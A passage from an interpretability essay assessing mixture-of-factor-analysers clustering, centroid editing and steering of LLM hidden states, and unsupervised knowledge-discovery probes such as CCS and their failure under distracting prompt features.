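To find which part of the MFA produced these effects, Shafran and colleagues restricted edits to the centroids of the Gemma MFAs. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that the model stores these facts as regions. But the MCQA score fell from 80% to 39%, so the position of the answer depends on differences within regions.

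A single factor model, which has one set of directions for all the data and no clusters, matched the full MFA on RAVEL. Centroids are therefore enough to edit these facts but not necessary, and the RAVEL scores don't favor regions over directions.

The four colour-and-language points show how both can work. To turn the red French point (3, 1) blue, we can replace the red centroid (3, 0) with the blue one (−3, 0) and keep the offset, which gives (−3, 1). Reversing the sign of the colour coordinate gives the same point, so a test that uses only the edited point can't show which description is right. But with K = 2, swapping centroids can't change French to English, because both centroids have a language coordinate of zero. The fall on MCQA could have a similar cause.

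The single factor model scored only 35.0% on MCQA for Gemma and 34.8% for Llama, which Shafran and colleagues take as support for local regions. But the models also differ in how many vectors they have. An MFA with 100 components and 25 directions each stores 2,600 vectors, and the largest MCQA setting stores 12,750. The single factor model has only as many directions as one component, at most 50. PCA has no clusters either, but it can use as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions. It scored 77.9% on Gemma, close to MFA, and 74.3% on Llama, higher than MFA. The single factor model may therefore have failed because it had too few directions, not because it lacked regions.

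EP did much worse in Rumbelow's test on RAVEL, which used 203 regions built from general text and rebuilt each hidden state from a single region's direction. The score for changing the intended fact was 0.05–0.06 out of 1, and the score for leaving other facts alone was 0.49–0.53. This edit discards about half the variance in the hidden state, so it is a harsh test of whether the regions are meaningful. The result still shows that a cluster can be useful for detecting concepts but poor for editing them.

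### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether MFAs can steer what a model writes. They moved a hidden state x part of the way to a region's centroid μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

For SAEs and difference in means, they instead added a multiple of the concept's direction. They tried a range of strengths for each centroid or feature and generated eight continuations of the prompt "I think that" at each strength. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it fitted the concept's description and on how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so it was low if either rating was low.

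On Gemma, MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher, although layer 8 brought the average down. MFA scored higher because its text matched the concept better, since the text was somewhat less fluent (an average of 0.84–0.90 on Gemma, compared with 0.97–1.00 for SAEs). ReFT-r1 and telling the model what to write about both did better than any unsupervised method.

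MFA's lead over SAEs depends on the steering method. In a smaller test on layer 18 of Gemma, MFA scored higher than SAEs (0.24 against 0.18) when steering moved the activation towards the centroid or SAE direction, but lower (0.12 against 0.20) when steering added the centroid or direction to it. All four scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a centroid works as a location in the space and not as a direction.

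Moving a point towards a centroid also erases other information. If we move the point (3, 1) halfway to the blue centroid (−3, 0), we get (0, 0.5), which has lost all its red and half its language. Adding (−6, 0) instead would turn the point blue without changing its language. The test barely detects this loss because its prompt, "I think that", has almost no content to lose. Using a prompt with a distinct subject and style would show whether moving towards a centroid changes one concept or overwrites most of the context.

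The descriptions may matter too, because the SAE feature descriptions were again based only on each feature's strongest examples. A feature could have a consistent effect and still get a low rating because its description is wrong.

A more drastic edit in the Qwen run replaced the hidden state at the last token of a prompt with one that pointed towards a cluster's centroid but was the same distance from the overall mean. In one example, the cluster held occurrences of "org" in the import lines of Java programs, and the prompt ended in "import java". Qwen would normally have continued with the name of a package in the "java" family, but after the edit it continued with one in the "org" family. In another example, the cluster held full stops at the ends of sentences. The prompt broke off after "was", but after the edit, Qwen started a new sentence with a capital letter.

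In both cases, Qwen continued as if the last token had been a typical member of the cluster. This is good evidence that the centroids resemble states that the later layers can process, which an average of unrelated states might not. But two examples are little evidence about the other clusters, and nobody compared the centroids with other replacements. The hidden state from any single occurrence of "org" might have the same effect, as might the average of a few neighbouring states that no algorithm had grouped. Neither example involves a subtle distinction like the one between the medical "in" and other uses of the word.

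### Why a successful edit doesn't show that the border is real

The evenly filled line makes the problem exact. Suppose that the probability of the model answering "hot" equals a hidden state's position on the line, from 0 to 1. If we cut the line at any point c, the two clusters have their centroids at c/2 and (1 + c)/2. The distance between the centroids is always one half:

(1 + c)/2 − c/2 = 1/2

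Moving a hidden state from the lower centroid to the upper one therefore raises the probability of "hot" by 50 percentage points, whether we put the border in the middle, at 0.1 or anywhere else. The edit works because position on the line affects the answer.

On this line, a step of 0.1 changes the probability by 10 points everywhere. To test a border, researchers could move hidden states by equal distances within a cluster and across its edge. If the border marks a real division in the model, steps across it should change the output more than equal steps inside the cluster. The comparison should also include arbitrary borders, such as those from another random seed. Neither the MFA steering comparison nor the Qwen examples included this test. Llama's answers change gradually between Wednesday and Thursday, which gives little support for a sharp border there.

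Even a sudden change in the output would not mean there is a gap between groups of hidden states. A later layer might switch its output at 0.5 although the hidden states are spread evenly along the line. A cluster border at 0.5 would then match a distinction the model uses, even though no gap separates the clusters.

### When the most prominent distinction is not the intended one

Another way to test unsupervised methods is to start with a known concept and see whether they find it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced methods for finding what a model takes to be true. Each question appears twice, once with each possible answer, and the two hidden states form a contrast pair. One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels to give the two answers probabilities that add up to one and are far from 50%:

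loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

A simpler method subtracts the two hidden states in each pair and splits the differences in two along the direction of greatest spread.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth also minimise the CCS loss. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter q, let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. If a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The theorem shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

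Farquhar and colleagues gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means with K = 2 all separated the positive reviews from the negative ones well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the others. The methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), because k-means, PCA and many of the CCS probes now separated the prompts by the added word instead.

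In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a harder version, Alice never gave her opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers. K-means and PCA mostly predicted the correct ones.

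Farquhar and colleagues caution that the methods may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The hidden states could simply encode whether the word for her opinion matches the answer in the prompt, so matching the label doesn't show that the model represents what she believes.

The clusters in these failures aren't artifacts, because "Banana" and "Shed" were in the prompts and the model's hidden states differed between them. But clusters don't necessarily show the distinction the researcher had in mind. The same is true when K-means with K = 2 splits the four points by colour. Chinchilla's hidden states still contained the reviews' sentiment, visible as subgroups within the groups for Alice's opinion. Using more clusters might have separated the reviews by sentiment, but someone would still have had to recognise which split corresponded to it.

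A distinction can also stand out in the activations without having much effect on what the model does. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* points out that stretching the hidden states along one direction, then rescaling the next layers to compensate, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The stretched direction would then account for most of the variance and so largely determine the clusters.

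*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) uses clusters to remove such distractions. The method averages the two hidden states in each contrast pair, which largely cancels the difference between the answers and keeps what the pair has in common, such as an added word. It then clusters these averages with HDBSCAN and normalises the hidden states within each cluster separately. On Mistral-7B with distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the variance-based method from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. The clusters are useful here because they capture something other than the intended concept. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about Alice and companies on three other models, so that failure may be less general than the one with random words.

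A newer method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), has the same basic problem. It searches for labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict from one another. In one task, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the preference was arbitrary, but a real concept that the model doesn't represent prominently could be just as hard to find.

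*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using distractions that were less artificial. One dataset contained public statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. On online comments, they tended to find toxicity whichever property the prompt named. Canavan and colleagues also combined several unsupervised probes, in the hope that one would find the intended concept, and tried adding labels from an easier task to rule out the wrong ones. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.
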